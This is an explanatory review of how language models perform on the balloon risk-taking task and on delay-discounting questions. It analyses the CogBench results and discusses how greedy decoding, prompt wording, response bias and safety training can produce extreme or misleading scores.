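# Risk-taking and delay discounting in language models: why measured behaviour is extreme and varies between models

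## The balloon game, the delayed-reward questions and how a language model takes them

Risk-taking and impatience are two of the traits psychologists measure most often when they study decision-making. Taking a risk means accepting a chance of loss for a chance of a larger gain. Impatience, technically called delay discounting, means valuing a reward less the later it arrives. The standard test of risk-taking is a computer game in which the player pumps up a balloon that may burst, and the standard test of delay discounting is a list of choices between money now and more money later.

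Researchers now give the same tests to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. In *CogBench*, Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues (2024) compared 35 models. The models either never pumped or never stopped, and their patience ranged from very short-sighted to very far-sighted. The researchers interpreted the balloon result as a sign that models struggle to grasp risk. Whether that is right depends a good deal on what the tests require and how a program that handles only text takes them.

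### The balloon task

Lejuez, Richards and colleagues (2002) introduced the Balloon Analogue Risk Task (BART) in *Evaluation of a behavioral measure of risk taking* and tested it with 86 participants. The player sees a small balloon and a pump. Each pump adds a fixed amount to a temporary bank. The amount is five cents in the original, and one point in the versions for language models and in the arithmetic below. The player can stop at any moment and keep what is in the bank. If the balloon bursts first, the player loses everything earned on that balloon, and a new balloon appears.

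The burst points are hidden. Each balloon is equally likely to burst at any pump from the first up to a set maximum. The original game had balloons of three colours, with maximums of 8, 32 and 128, and players weren't told what the colours meant. Later studies often used only the balloon with the maximum of 128. In one of them, *DAT1 Polymorphism Is Associated with Risk Taking*, players were told that a balloon could burst anywhere between the first pump and the point where it filled the screen, and they had to learn the rest by bursting some.

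The usual score is the average number of pumps on balloons that did not burst, and a higher score counts as more risk-taking. Lejuez and colleagues found that this score rose with sensation seeking, impulsivity and how often participants reported addictive, unhealthy or unsafe behaviour. That link to behaviour outside the laboratory is a large part of the task's appeal. But Frey, Pantoja and Lob pooled 220 studies in *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing 20 Years of Evidence* (2026) and found a correlation with real-world behaviour of only 0.02.

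### The best number of pumps

Suppose a player decides in advance to pump n times. The plan works if the burst point lies above n, and N − n of the N possible burst points do. So the player earns n points with probability (N − n)/N and otherwise nothing. The expected value of the plan, meaning its average payoff with each outcome weighted by its probability, is

E(n) = n(N − n)/N

This is a parabola that starts at zero, peaks at N/4 when n = N/2, and falls back to zero at n = N.

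| Maximum N | Chance that the first pump bursts the balloon | Best number of pumps | Average points at the best number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 in 8 | 4 | 2 |
| 32 | 1 in 32 | 16 | 8 |
| 128 | 1 in 128 | 64 | 32 |

Calculating the value of each pump separately gives the same answer. With n points in the bank and the balloon intact, N − n burst points remain possible, so the next pump bursts the balloon with probability 1/(N − n). A burst loses the n points, and a safe pump adds one. On average, the next pump changes the bank by (N − 2n − 1)/(N − n). For N = 128, this is slightly positive after 63 pumps and slightly negative after 64.

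A player who never pumps earns no points, and neither does a player who pumps every balloon until it bursts. A total of zero can therefore come from either the most cautious play possible or the most reckless.

A player does very badly in the balloon game only by pumping very few or very many times. *Risky decision-making is associated with residential choice in healthy older adults* reports that people typically pump the largest balloon about half as often as they should. But a plan of 32 pumps still earns 24 points on average, three quarters of the highest possible average.

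The pump count doesn't measure risk attitude alone. Risk attitude is how readily someone accepts risk when the odds and payoffs are held fixed, but in this game, each extra pump up to the 64th makes the outcome more uncertain and also raises the average payoff. A player who pumps 50 times instead of 20 may have more appetite for risk, or may just be better at collecting points. *Burst Beliefs* (De Groot, 2020), a review of the task's methodological problems, includes this one. Since players don't know N, a low count can also come from guessing N too low.

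The usual score averages over unburst balloons, so it can't be calculated for a player who never stops. This problem matters more for models than for people. Coda-Forno and colleagues ran into it and counted inflation attempts on all balloons instead. That count works for every player, but it can be misread. On the largest balloon, a player who never stops averages 64.5 attempts, because every run ends in a burst. This is very close to the best planned number, 64, yet a player who follows the 64-pump plan averages only about 48 attempts, because half of those balloons burst before the plan is complete.

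### Money now or more money later

A delay-discounting question offers a choice between two sums of money paid at different times. Coda-Forno and colleagues, for example, asked models to choose between $500 now and $550 in 12 months. Someone who takes the $500 values the later $550 at less than $500 today, and a series of such choices shows how fast value falls with delay.

There are two standard curves for that fall. In exponential discounting a reward loses the same fraction of its value with every day of waiting: V = A·e^(−rD), where A is the amount, D the delay in days and r a constant. In hyperbolic discounting

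V = A/(1 + kD)

and the number k, the discount rate, sets how steep the curve is. A higher k means less patience. Tannira and Bettencourt (2026), in *Why wait?*, state the difference compactly: a constant rate of decline gives the exponential curve, and a rate that itself declines gives a hyperbolic one. With the formula above, the proportional loss per day is k/(1 + kD), so the first days of waiting hurt most. Psychologists tend to use the hyperbola because it fits people's answers well.

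*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) gives a k of 0.013 per day for a human comparison group and 0.0016 for versions of Claude and Gemini. At the human rate, 1 + kD is 1.39 for a delay of 30 days, so $100 due then is worth about $72 now. At the models' rate, 1 + kD is 1.048, and the same $100 is worth about $95. A reward loses half its value at a delay of 1/k days, which is 77 days at the human rate and 625 at the models' rate.

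The shape of the curve matters because of present bias, an extra preference for rewards available immediately. Someone with a hyperbolic k of 0.013 would take $75 today over $100 in 30 days, since the $100 is worth only $72 to them now. If both rewards are delayed by another 60 days, the $75 is worth about $42 and the $100 about $46, so the same person would wait for the $100. An exponential discounter never switches, because the extra 60 days shrink both values by the same factor. Experimenters can therefore test for present bias by asking the same question twice, once with the earlier reward available today and once with both rewards delayed. The *CogBench* questions include $500 now against $600 in 12 months, and $500 in 12 months against $600 in 24 months.

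The most common instrument is the Monetary Choice Questionnaire, which has 27 such choices. *Differential relationships between discount rates and health behaviors* gives the delays as 7 to 186 days and the later sums as $25 to $85. Each item has its own k, the discount rate at which the two options are worth the same. It is 0.00016 for "$54 today or $55 in 117 days", where only a very patient person would wait for the extra dollar, and about 0.25 for "$11 today or $30 in 7 days", where anyone but a very impatient person would wait.

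The experimenter scores the answers by finding where a person switches from waiting to taking the money now, and sets k halfway (on a logarithmic scale) between the items on either side. The questionnaire does this separately for small, medium and large sums, then combines the three results. The experimenter also calculates a consistency figure, which is the share of answers that the estimated k would predict. This figure deserves as much attention as k, because the procedure returns a k even for someone who answers haphazardly. The estimate also has a lower and an upper limit, so anyone who always waits gets a k near 0.00016, however patient they really are.

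Taking the money early does not necessarily reflect temperament either. Tannira and Bettencourt trace discounting to impatience itself, to the risk that the reward never comes, and to changes in what it will be worth by then. A one-line question about $500 specifies none of these, so whoever answers has to supply them.

### How a language model takes the tests

A language model receives a piece of text, the prompt, and continues it. It works in tokens, which are chunks of text about as long as a short word. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one and adds it to the text. In the experiments described here, only what the prompt contains carries over from one question to the next.

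The experimenter has to write the whole balloon game out in words. The prompt that Coda-Forno and colleagues used explains the rules, labels the three kinds of balloon A, B and C instead of using colours, and sets the goal of scoring as many points as possible over 30 balloons. It then lists the type, number of pumps and points for each earlier balloon, and whether it exploded. The model can learn about burst points only from this list. The prompt ends with a question about whether to inflate the current balloon or skip it, followed by the word "Option". The next token, a 1 or a 0, is the model's move. The experimenter's program works out what happens to the balloon and adds the result to the prompt for a later question.

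Delay questions are simpler to set up than the balloon game because each is a single choice. The model receives no money in either task. This seems to matter little for people, who discount real and hypothetical rewards at similar rates, but for a model there is no paid condition to compare against.

How the software picks a token matters. Suppose a model gives "inflate" a probability of 0.55 and "stop" 0.45. A setting called temperature controls how the software chooses between them. At temperature 1, it draws at random with those probabilities. At any other temperature T above zero, it first raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales them to add up to one, so "inflate" gets 0.60 at T = 0.5 and 0.88 at T = 0.1. At temperature zero, it always picks the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding, so the same prompt gives the same answer every time.

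Suppose a second model has the first model's probabilities reversed, with 0.45 for "inflate" and 0.55 for "stop". If neither model's probabilities change as the balloon grows, the two would average about 1.2 and 0.8 pumps per balloon at temperature 1, ignoring bursts. Under greedy decoding, the first would never stop and the second would never pump. Coda-Forno and colleagues set the temperature to zero, so a slight preference and an overwhelming one would have produced identical behaviour in their tests. This doesn't prove that their extreme results came from slight preferences.

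One remedy is to record the token probabilities instead of sampling from them. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) do this for the balloon task and their questionnaires in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*. This shows how strongly a model favours an answer, but it does not remove response bias, the tendency to choose an answer for its position, label or wording rather than its content. A model that tends to answer "1" will look cautious or reckless depending on which option is labelled "1".

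The type of model also matters. A base model has learned only to continue text, so after "Option" it supplies whatever would be likely to come next in that kind of document. A chat model is a base model trained further to follow instructions and give answers that users like, which may well give it its own tendencies in gambling or saving. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, so it can do something like the sum above once it has guessed N from the record of past balloons. The standard *CogBench* set-up allowed one token per answer, so no model in it could write out a calculation first.

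### What "representing risk" can mean

The claim that a model does or doesn't grasp risk can mean at least three things, and it takes different experiments to check them.

The weakest claim is that a model's choices respond to odds and stakes, which can be tested by changing the odds and leaving the rest of the prompt alone. *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) tests this with poker, where most models played fewer hands as the cost of entering a hand went up. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) used a betting game with stated odds. People bet more as the odds improved, but two of the models staked around 90% whatever the odds.

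A model that takes the odds into account could still behave this uniformly. A player who cares only about the average payoff should stake as much as possible whenever the odds favour a bet, and both of those models scored at least as well as people overall. A better test changes the odds enough to change the right answer. Swapping a 128-pump balloon for an 8-pump one does that, because 64 pumps is the best plan for the first but is certain to burst the second.

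A different claim is that risk can be read from the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing a prompt. Researchers record activations for many prompts and train a simple classifier, called a probe, to recover a quantity such as the odds of a gamble or the length of a delay. If the probe succeeds on new prompts, the activations contain information that predicts that quantity, but the probe may only be detecting wording, such as the word "risky". Good evidence comes from prompts whose wording suggests high risk when the odds indicate low risk, or the reverse.

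The strongest claim is that this internal information drives the choice. A probe can't establish that, because a network may carry information it never uses for the decision, so researchers have to intervene. In steering, they add a chosen direction to the activations and see whether the answers change. Pushing a network in almost any direction has some effect, so Kocielnik and colleagues compare each effect with the effects of random directions of matched strength. The layers that are best for reading information aren't always the best for steering. In a small Qwen model, Rios-Sialer and colleagues could read time preference best at layer 26, but steering worked best at layers 19 to 22. Successful steering shows only that the direction can change choices. To show that the model normally relies on that information, researchers also need to remove it and check that the choices stop following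 the odds.

A balloon score can only test the first of these claims. A model that never pumps any balloon isn't responding to the odds in that game, but its activations could still represent them.

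## Balloon-game experiments: models that never pump and models that never stop

The idea that language models play the balloon game in an all-or-nothing way comes from a single experiment, the balloon part of *CogBench*. It tested 35 models from 2023 or earlier, including GPT-4, Claude-2 and Meta's openly downloadable LLaMA-2 models. None was a reasoning model, and newer systems have since replaced them. The result therefore describes an older generation of models, but it still needs a close look because the paper's explanation is only one of several possible ones.

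### What the models did

The three types of balloon had the same burst chances as in the original game, so the best numbers of pumps calculated earlier also apply to the models. Coda-Forno and colleagues gave each model ten runs with ten balloons of each type, or 300 balloons in total. Longer runs would have produced a record too long for some models to take in. The researchers also shuffled which letter stood for which type, in case a model favoured one letter. Decoding was greedy, so the runs differed only because of the shuffling and the random burst points.

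Every model did badly on the balloon game, including GPT-4 and Claude-1, which reached human level on the benchmark's other five performance measures. The pump counts showed that models either took no risks at all or always risked everything. That description comes from a discussion of seven well-known models, and charts in the appendix cover all 35.

LLaMA-2-70, a base model with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), and its chat version both scored zero, but for opposite reasons. One never pumped the balloon and the other never stopped pumping, a difference that the scores alone would hide. Coda-Forno and colleagues use the pair to argue, with solid evidence, that researchers should measure behaviour as well as performance.

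### A score for players who never stop

The usual balloon score is the average number of pumps on balloons that didn't burst. *Polygenic contributions to performance on the Balloon Analogue Risk Task* explains that bursts artificially restrict the range of pumping. If a player meant to pump 100 times but the balloon burst on pump 12, only 12 pumps would be recorded. Leaving out burst balloons gives a better idea of how far the player meant to go.

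Coda-Forno and colleagues instead counted attempted pumps on all balloons, including those that burst, so that models that never stopped would also have a score. But bursts limit how high that score can go.

The size of that limit follows from the burst scheme. A player makes attempt number i only if the balloon has survived the first i − 1 pumps, which happens with probability (N − i + 1)/N. Adding up these probabilities for a player who plans n pumps gives the average number of attempts:

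A(n) = n − n(n − 1)/(2N)

For a player who never stops, n equals N and the formula reduces to (N + 1)/2. This gives 64.5 attempts on the largest balloon, 16.5 on the middle one and 4.5 on the smallest, an average of 28.5 across the three balloons. The best plans, which are 64, 16 and 4 pumps, give 48.25, 12.25 and 3.25 attempts, an average of about 21.

| Way of playing | Average attempts per balloon | Average points per balloon | Average points over 30 balloons |
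|---|---|---|---|
| Never pump | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pump once, then stop | 1 | 0.9 | 28 |
| Half the best number for each type (32, 16 → 8, 4 → 2) | 12.4 | 10.5 | 315 |
| Best number for each type (64, 16, 4) | 21.3 | 14 | 420 |
| 64 pumps on every balloon | 23.1 | 10.7 | 320 |
| 100 pumps on every balloon | 27.4 | 7.3 | 219 |
| Never stop | 28.5 | 0 | 0 |

These figures are for a player who follows the plan from the first balloon. A player who has to learn the three types by bursting some balloons would earn fewer than 420 points.

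Attempts per balloon barely separate players at the top of the scale. A player who stops at 100 pumps and a player who never stops differ by only about one attempt per balloon, although the first earns 219 points and the second none. Because of luck, the average over ten runs for a player who never stops would typically fall within about 1.3 of 28.5. That is precise enough to distinguish never stopping from the best play, but only the points can distinguish it from a plan of 100 pumps.

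Splitting the attempts by balloon type would not help much, because a player who never stops would still appear to adjust sensibly to the odds. Such a player makes an average of 64.5 attempts on the safest balloon and 4.5 on the most dangerous one, but only because the dangerous balloon bursts sooner.

The comparison with people is rougher. Coda-Forno and colleagues rescaled every measure so that a random player scores zero and the average person scores one. People typically pump the largest balloons about half as often as they should. If they did the same with all three types, they would make about 12 attempts per balloon, well away from both extremes. A random player who tosses a coin before every pump would make about one, so a model that never pumps would score very close to a random player on the rescaled chart.

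### Whether the extremes show a poor grasp of risk

Coda-Forno and colleagues took the extreme pump counts as a sign of "a struggle for LLMs to apprehend risks". Never pumping and never stopping both guarantee zero points, so neither is a gamble with the final score. This makes their description of the two as taking no risks and risking everything misleading, though natural.

Pumping once and then stopping is better than never pumping or never stopping. The first pump usually earns a point, and a burst loses nothing because the bank is still empty. Pumping once is therefore better than never pumping, however much someone dislikes risk.

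So no risk attitude explains either extreme if the player cares only about points. A player who dislikes bursting balloons for its own sake might refuse to pump at all. The prompt somewhat encourages this with its instruction to get as many points as possible "without popping the balloon". But a dislike of bursting balloons can't explain the models that never stopped.

This supports part of the researchers' conclusion, that the models were failing at the game and had no strategy that could be called timid or bold. It is harder to say why they failed, and never pumping and never stopping aren't equally informative failures.

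By the last balloon, the prompt for a model that never stopped contained 29 lines, each reporting that it had pumped a balloon until it burst and earned nothing. Over ten runs, the model would have chosen to inflate about 8,550 times and never to stop. This is good evidence that it wasn't using the record of earlier balloons to decide when to stop.

A model that never pumped had 29 lines reporting no pumps, no points and no bursts. Those lines contained no information about when balloons burst, so the model's choices can't show whether it would have learned from such information. It had been given the rule that points come only from inflating, but it either didn't infer that never pumping would earn nothing or didn't act on that inference.

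Other parts of the benchmark suggest that the models are not generally unable to deal with chance. The seven well-known models all did well on a test of probabilistic reasoning. The prompt described a wheel of fortune that selects one of two urns, gave the mix of coloured balls in each urn, and stated the colour of the ball drawn. The model had to estimate the probability that the ball came from a particular urn. All seven also did well at choosing between slot machines that paid out 75% or 25% of the time, which they could tell apart only from a record of earlier wins and losses.

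It may matter that the better slot machine stays the same, so a model can settle on it and repeat one answer. In the balloon game, the right answer changes from "inflate" to "stop" partway through each balloon. A model that can't switch answers may do well with the slot machines and still earn nothing from the balloons.

The benchmark contains a partial test of this explanation. In another game, the better of two slot machines changed every 18 to 22 turns, and most of the models struggled with it, which is consistent with the explanation. But GPT-4 and Claude-1 coped with the changes and still failed the balloon game, so the explanation must be incomplete for those two.

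The set-up may also explain the extreme results. The published example prompt does not state how many times the player has already pumped the current balloon, and greedy decoding with one-token answers can turn even a slight preference into an extreme. A model could therefore pump zero times or the maximum number of times regardless of how it assessed the odds.

Coda-Forno and colleagues prompted five models to work step by step on two other measures, which raised accuracy on the urn problems by about 9%. They didn't try this on the balloon game, so we can't tell from the experiment whether GPT-4, for example, would have stopped in time if it could have written out a calculation.

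It is also unclear what the balloon score measures in a model. Coda-Forno and colleagues note that psychologists have studied how people's behaviour in these tasks relates to their behaviour elsewhere, but that nobody had yet shown such a link for language models. The experiment gives no evidence about whether a model that pumps every balloon until it bursts would be careful with a user's savings or files.

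### Open and proprietary models

Coda-Forno and colleagues also asked whether open models, whose parameters anyone can download, take more risks than proprietary ones. They expected so because companies often place hidden instructions ahead of the user's text, and these might make a proprietary model more cautious.

They tested this with a regression, which estimates how a score changes with one feature while holding other recorded features fixed. Open models instead had lower pump scores, with a coefficient of −0.612 for being open and a margin of 0.11 either side. The z value was −11.4, much further from zero than chance would normally produce if the statistical model were right. The version that Coda-Forno and colleagues published at the International Conference on Machine Learning covers 40 models and again reports that the open ones were less risk-prone.

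The sample makes this hard to interpret. Of the 35 models, 24 are LLaMA-2 models or descendants of them, and many of these differ mainly in how much text they can take in. The other five open models belong to two families, Falcon and MPT. The remaining six models are proprietary: three from OpenAI, two from Anthropic and one from Google.

Because related models tend to behave alike, the researchers used a multilevel regression that groups each original model with its fine-tuned versions. This works well for features that vary within a group, such as chat training, whose effect can be estimated by comparing LLaMA-2-70 with LLaMA-2-70-chat. But no group contains both an open and a proprietary model, so the estimated difference between open and proprietary models rests entirely on comparisons between about a dozen groups. A z value of −11.4 looks too extreme for so few groups, and it may come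 from treating closely related models or repeated runs as separate evidence.

Size also complicates the comparison between open and proprietary models. The researchers estimate that the smallest proprietary model has 100 billion parameters and the largest open one has 70 billion, so the two groups don't overlap. Controlling for size therefore requires assuming that the trend among the smaller models continues among the larger ones, which can't be checked with this data. Some of the sizes are also uncertain because companies don't always publish them, and the researchers warn that this may make the regression less precise.

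When scores sit at two extremes, a group's average mostly reflects how many of its models never stop pumping and how many never pump. With six proprietary models, one model switching from one extreme to the other would change the share of that group at each extreme by 17 percentage points. If the open models were "less risk-prone" on average, that would mean more of them never pumped and so earned zero, not that they played better or more carefully.

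So the regression describes these particular models and is weak evidence about open and proprietary models in general. It does count against the researchers' original expectation, because the proprietary models tested showed no sign of the extra caution that hidden instructions might have caused.

### Balloon tasks since 2024

A literature search up to late 2026 found no later study reporting how many times language models pump in the balloon game under ordinary conditions, so it is unknown whether the extremes have persisted in the models of 2025 and 2026. The closest thing to a retest is the steering study by Kocielnik and colleagues, which gave a balloon task to four open chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1, OLMo 3 and Ministral 3).

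In Kocielnik and colleagues' version, the model states in advance how many times it would pump. It answers only once per balloon, so a slight preference for inflating can't build up through repetition. The planned number is also known even if the balloon would have burst first, which removes the scoring problem in the earlier experiment. But the researchers were testing whether changing a model's activations would shift its choices and its self-reports together. They measured the size of those shifts, and their results don't establish where the models would normally stop or how that compares with people.

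*Centaur* (2024) describes a language model, also called Centaur, trained on transcripts of psychology experiments to predict what the participants chose. The transcripts include a balloon task in which 1,331 people made 1,496,974 choices. Centaur might well stop where people do, which would show that a language model can learn human stopping points from examples. It would reveal little about models without such training.

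*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) measured risk-taking with a different game, the Columbia Card Task, in which the player turns over cards for points and can stop at any time before hitting a loss card. As in the balloon game, the player has to decide when to stop. The main difference is that the player can see how many loss cards there are and how many points one would take away, so they don't have to discover the odds by losing.

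*Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* tested five models from 2025 on card and betting games, and they generally played close to optimally. It would be a little surprising if models like these still earned nothing from the balloons. But doing well at a betting game doesn't require stopping partway through a run of successes, so these results can't replace a balloon test.

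A proper retest would take little compute, because even a model that never stops makes only about 855 choices in a run of 30 balloons. It would need to record the planned number of pumps separately for each type of balloon, because an overall average can hide whether a player adjusts to the odds. A player who plans 20 pumps on every balloon bursts all of the smallest ones, yet makes 12.4 attempts on average, the same as a player who adjusts to the odds by planning 32, 8 or 2 pumps depending on the type.

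## How wording, decoding and training can push a model to zero or to the maximum

A model can pump zero times or the maximum number of times for reasons that have little to do with risk. The main possible causes are greedy decoding, the wording of the prompt, a bias towards one of the answer labels, and the model's training. One comparison in the balloon results, between LLaMA-2-70 and its chat version, bears on the effect of training. The evidence for the other causes comes from the design of the game or from experiments with other tests.

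### Greedy decoding

With sampling, a model that chooses "inflate" with the same probability p before every pump averages p/(1 − p) pumps, ignoring bursts. The two models described earlier, with probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45, would average about 1.2 and 0.8 pumps. Under greedy decoding, the first would choose "inflate" every time and the second would make no pumps.

With sampling, these two models would look alike, and both would score poorly. Allowing for bursts, they would earn about 30 and 21 points over the 30 balloons, compared with 420 for the best plan. To average 64 pumps, a model with a fixed probability would have to choose "inflate" about 98.5% of the time. A researcher who switched from greedy decoding to sampling might therefore describe the same models as "extremely cautious" instead of "all or nothing".

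Greedy decoding produces an extreme only if the same answer stays more probable throughout a balloon. The prompt that Coda-Forno and colleagues published leaves out the current pump count, so if a model received exactly that text before every pump, the same answer would always be more probable.

The models may not have received exactly that text. The example includes a record of balloons pumped once, four times and five times without a burst. A greedily decoded model couldn't have stopped at those points unless its prompt had changed. The researchers may have made up the record as an illustration, or the real prompts may have contained more information. They also mention no cap on the number of pumps. With a low cap, a model that always inflates could have banked some points, so the cap's effect should be visible in the scores.

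Other tests suggest that models can be extreme without greedy decoding. In *How Ethical Should AI Be?*, Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2024) offered 30 models an imaginary $10 and asked how much they would stake on a bet with equal chances of doubling the stake or losing it. They asked each model 100 times and sampled the answers. Baichuan-vicuna-7b staked the whole $10 every time, even at temperature 1, and CodeShell-7B-Chat staked everything every time when the sum was $100 or $500. A slight preference for staking everything wouldn't give such uniform answers under sampling. The researchers replaced refusals with the model's average answer, which makes answers look more uniform, but these two models rarely refused a related question about their attitude to risk.

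The bet in this game has an average gain of zero, so a player who likes risk should stake everything and one who dislikes it should stake nothing. In the balloon game, by contrast, both extremes earn nothing.

*Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared temperatures directly by giving 28 models the St. Petersburg game. In this game, someone flips a coin until it lands heads. The prize is $2 for heads on the first flip, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. Each possible number of flips adds $1 to the average payoff, so the average is infinite, yet people will pay only a small amount to play. Temperature made little difference to whether a model went to the extreme, as 25 of the 28 models offered a finite amount at temperature 0 and 26 did at 0.7. But each model gave a single number, so a slight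 preference could not build up over repeated choices as it can in the balloon task.

### The wording of the balloon prompt

The balloon question ends with a choice between 1 for "skip" and 0 for "inflate". This coding is odd because 1 often stands for "yes" or for taking an action. "Skip" is also unclear, since it could mean to stop inflating, as the rules describe, or just to miss a turn.

The instructions state the goal twice, first as collecting as many points as possible "without popping the balloon" and then as maximising the final score. The two versions conflict because even the first pump can burst a balloon. A model that took the first version literally would never pump, but maximising the score requires accepting many bursts.

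The prompt leaves out the burst odds, as the original game did, so a model has to discover them before it can take them into account. The published example may also contain a mistake, since it lists balloon 5 as already burst and then asks for a decision about the same balloon.

The record of earlier balloons may also encourage repetition. Language models learn to continue patterns in text, and a list of balloons that all had no pumps is very regular. This is an inference from the design. Such repetition could explain why a model stays at an extreme, but not how it got there, because the record is empty when the model makes its first choice.

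None of this shows how much the wording changed the balloon results, but experiments with other tests show that wording can have large effects. In *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, Wang, Li and Chen (2025) gave six small open models a 13-question financial risk questionnaire, with instructions in a neutral, aggressive or cautious tone. A higher score means more risk-taking, and the lowest possible score is 13. The table gives the average scores for five of the models.

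| Model | Type | Neutral wording | Aggressive wording | Cautious wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Base | 27.8 | 31.2 | 21.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Chat | 25.6 | 42.2 | 14.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Base | 26.9 | 38.2 | 17.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Chat | 22.7 | 44.6 | 15.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Reasoning | 24.9 | 31.4 | 21.5 |

Tone affected the chat models much more than the base models. The gap between aggressive and cautious wording was about 27 points for the Llama chat model and 10 for its base model. Chat models learn to follow instructions, so a phrase like "without popping the balloon" might also affect them more. But the tone in these prompts was deliberate, and a single phrase in a long set of rules may have much less effect.

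A model's answer can also move toward a number in the prompt. In the plain St. Petersburg game, the median offer was $20 at temperature 0 and $10 at temperature 0.7. Huang and colleagues then added a sentence giving the player a total of $100 or $10,000, and they classified 13 of the 28 models as offering nearly the whole amount. When the player had $10,000 and 100 plays, 15 models at temperature 0 offered about $100 per play, which would use up the whole budget.

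Adding the words "Imagine you are a human" only partly reduced this sort of answer. Across four variations of the game, a model's offers followed a mathematical limit in 40 of 112 cases, down from 53.

### Response bias

In the balloon prompt, "skip" is always option 1 and listed first, and "inflate" is option 0, so a bias towards either digit looks like caution or recklessness. Coda-Forno and colleagues shuffled the letters for the balloon types but don't describe shuffling "skip" and "inflate".

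Even a slight preference for one answer label could push a model to either extreme. Suppose a model would choose "inflate" with probability 0.45 if labels had no effect, and labelling an answer "0" multiplies its odds by 1.5. If "inflate" is labelled 0, its probability rises to 0.55, and under greedy decoding the model never stops inflating. If the labels are swapped, the probability falls to 0.35 and the model never inflates at all.

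Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, measured how much of the difference between models comes from response bias. They tested 56 chat models: 46 open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and ten proprietary models, including versions of Claude, GPT-5.4 and Gemini. The main analysis used 29 scales and tasks, of which five were personality scales from a 300-item questionnaire and 24 measured risk-taking. Earlier, 20,993 people had taken the personality scales and 1,507 had taken the risk measures.

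The method depends on items that point in opposite directions. "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool" both measure neuroticism, and an anxious person would agree with one and disagree with the other. Someone who tends to agree with everything would agree with both. Let F be the average answer to items where agreeing indicates the trait, R the average answer to items where disagreeing does, and m the midpoint of the scale. Then

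trait = m + (F − R)/2

response bias = (F + R)/2 − m

For example, a model that answers 4 to every item on a five-point scale has a trait score of 3, the midpoint, and a response bias of 1. The same method works for gambles if the risky option is A in some questions and B in others.

F and R were negatively correlated among people (−0.69 to −0.82 for the five personality traits) but positively correlated among models (0.61 to 0.81). The researchers calculated that response bias accounted for 81–90% of the differences between models and 9–16% of those between people. Five of the models gave the same number for every personality item.

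Those percentages are for personality, not risk. The researchers also calculated an index of response bias for the tests with items in both directions. It averaged 0.51 for the models' answers on risk and 0.30 for those on personality, so the bias seems to be worse for risk.

Response bias can also make a test look more reliable than it is. Psychologists often use Cronbach's alpha to check whether a test's items agree with each other, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. On tests where all or nearly all the items pointed the same way, alpha for the models was 0.85 to 0.96, which would normally count as very good. On balanced tests, it fell to about zero. The balloon prompt is like the unbalanced tests, because "inflate" is always 0. Giving the same answer thousands of times therefore doesn't show that a model has a stable attitude to risk.

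Meyer and colleagues repeated the analysis under ten sets of conditions and found a strong link between unbalanced tests and apparent reliability in all of them. The model saw its earlier items in some conditions and got each item in a new conversation in others. The researchers also compared written answers with token probabilities. So this bias doesn't depend on a model seeing its past answers. Greedy decoding doesn't create the bias either, but could still exaggerate it.

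The study has important limits as an explanation of the balloon results. The main results don't include the balloon task, which the researchers used only in a side experiment where they replayed people's games and recorded the probabilities that the models gave to the next move. Only two of the behavioural tasks had items in both directions, and in one of them the direction matched whether the gamble was about gains or losses. Some of the apparent bias in that task could therefore be a real difference in how models treat gains and losses.

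The percentages also describe differences between models. If all 56 models had the same moderate attitude to risk, it would contribute nothing to those differences, and response bias could account for nearly all of them. The study is therefore strong evidence against ranking models by their scores on unbalanced tests, but it doesn't rule out that models have risk attitudes.

More capable models had less response bias, but still more than people. The index averaged 0.48 for open models and 0.23 for proprietary ones, and was 0.09 for the average person. Size alone made little difference among the open models. The 2023 models in the balloon experiment were probably at least as prone to response bias as these newer ones, though nobody has measured it in that game.

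### Chat and safety training

Chat training can change a model's risk choices directly, as well as making it more sensitive to wording. The second half of the study by Ouyang and colleagues is the clearest attempt to isolate the effect of safety training. They further trained a 7-billion-parameter version of the open model Mistral on questions with approved and disapproved answers. They had about 60 questions each for harmlessness, helpfulness and honesty, and kept a quarter of them for testing. A typical harmless answer was a refusal to explain how to make a bomb.

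The researchers trained one version of the model on each of the three sets and a fourth on all three combined. They then asked each version 180 times whether it was risk-averse, risk-neutral or risk-loving, and gave it the $10 bet 100 times. The percentages in the table exclude refusals.

| Version | Risk-averse | Risk-neutral | Risk-loving | Average stake out of $10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the extra training | 15% | 4% | 81% | $6.98 |
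| Harmlessness | 0% | 100% | 0% | $5.00 |
| Helpfulness | 1% | 99% | 0% | $4.98 |
| Honesty | 33% | 66% | 1% | $4.62 |
| All three | 98% | 2% | 0% | $1.82 |

(The paper's introduction describes the original model as mostly risk-neutral, but the detailed results show that most of its answers were risk-loving.)

The combined training clearly made this model more cautious, including in a more realistic task where it divided money between a US share index fund and government bonds. When the prompt gave average returns from recessions, the model put 43% of the money in the index fund before the training and 4% after it.

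It is less clear that the ethical content was responsible. All four new versions were trained on ethical questions, so there was no comparison with a model trained on a similar amount of unrelated material. The combined set was also about three times as large as each of the others, so its stronger effect may come partly from the amount of training. The harmlessness version staked exactly $5 all 100 times, which may mean only that it had learned "half" as a standard answer.

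The original model and the combined version both staked less when the instructions described them as a "risk-loving agent". The original model staked $6.16 instead of $6.98, and the combined version staked $0.99 instead of $1.82. Ouyang and colleagues cite the $0.99 stake as evidence that the caution is hard to reverse, but this is a weak test because the instruction didn't make even the original model take more risk.

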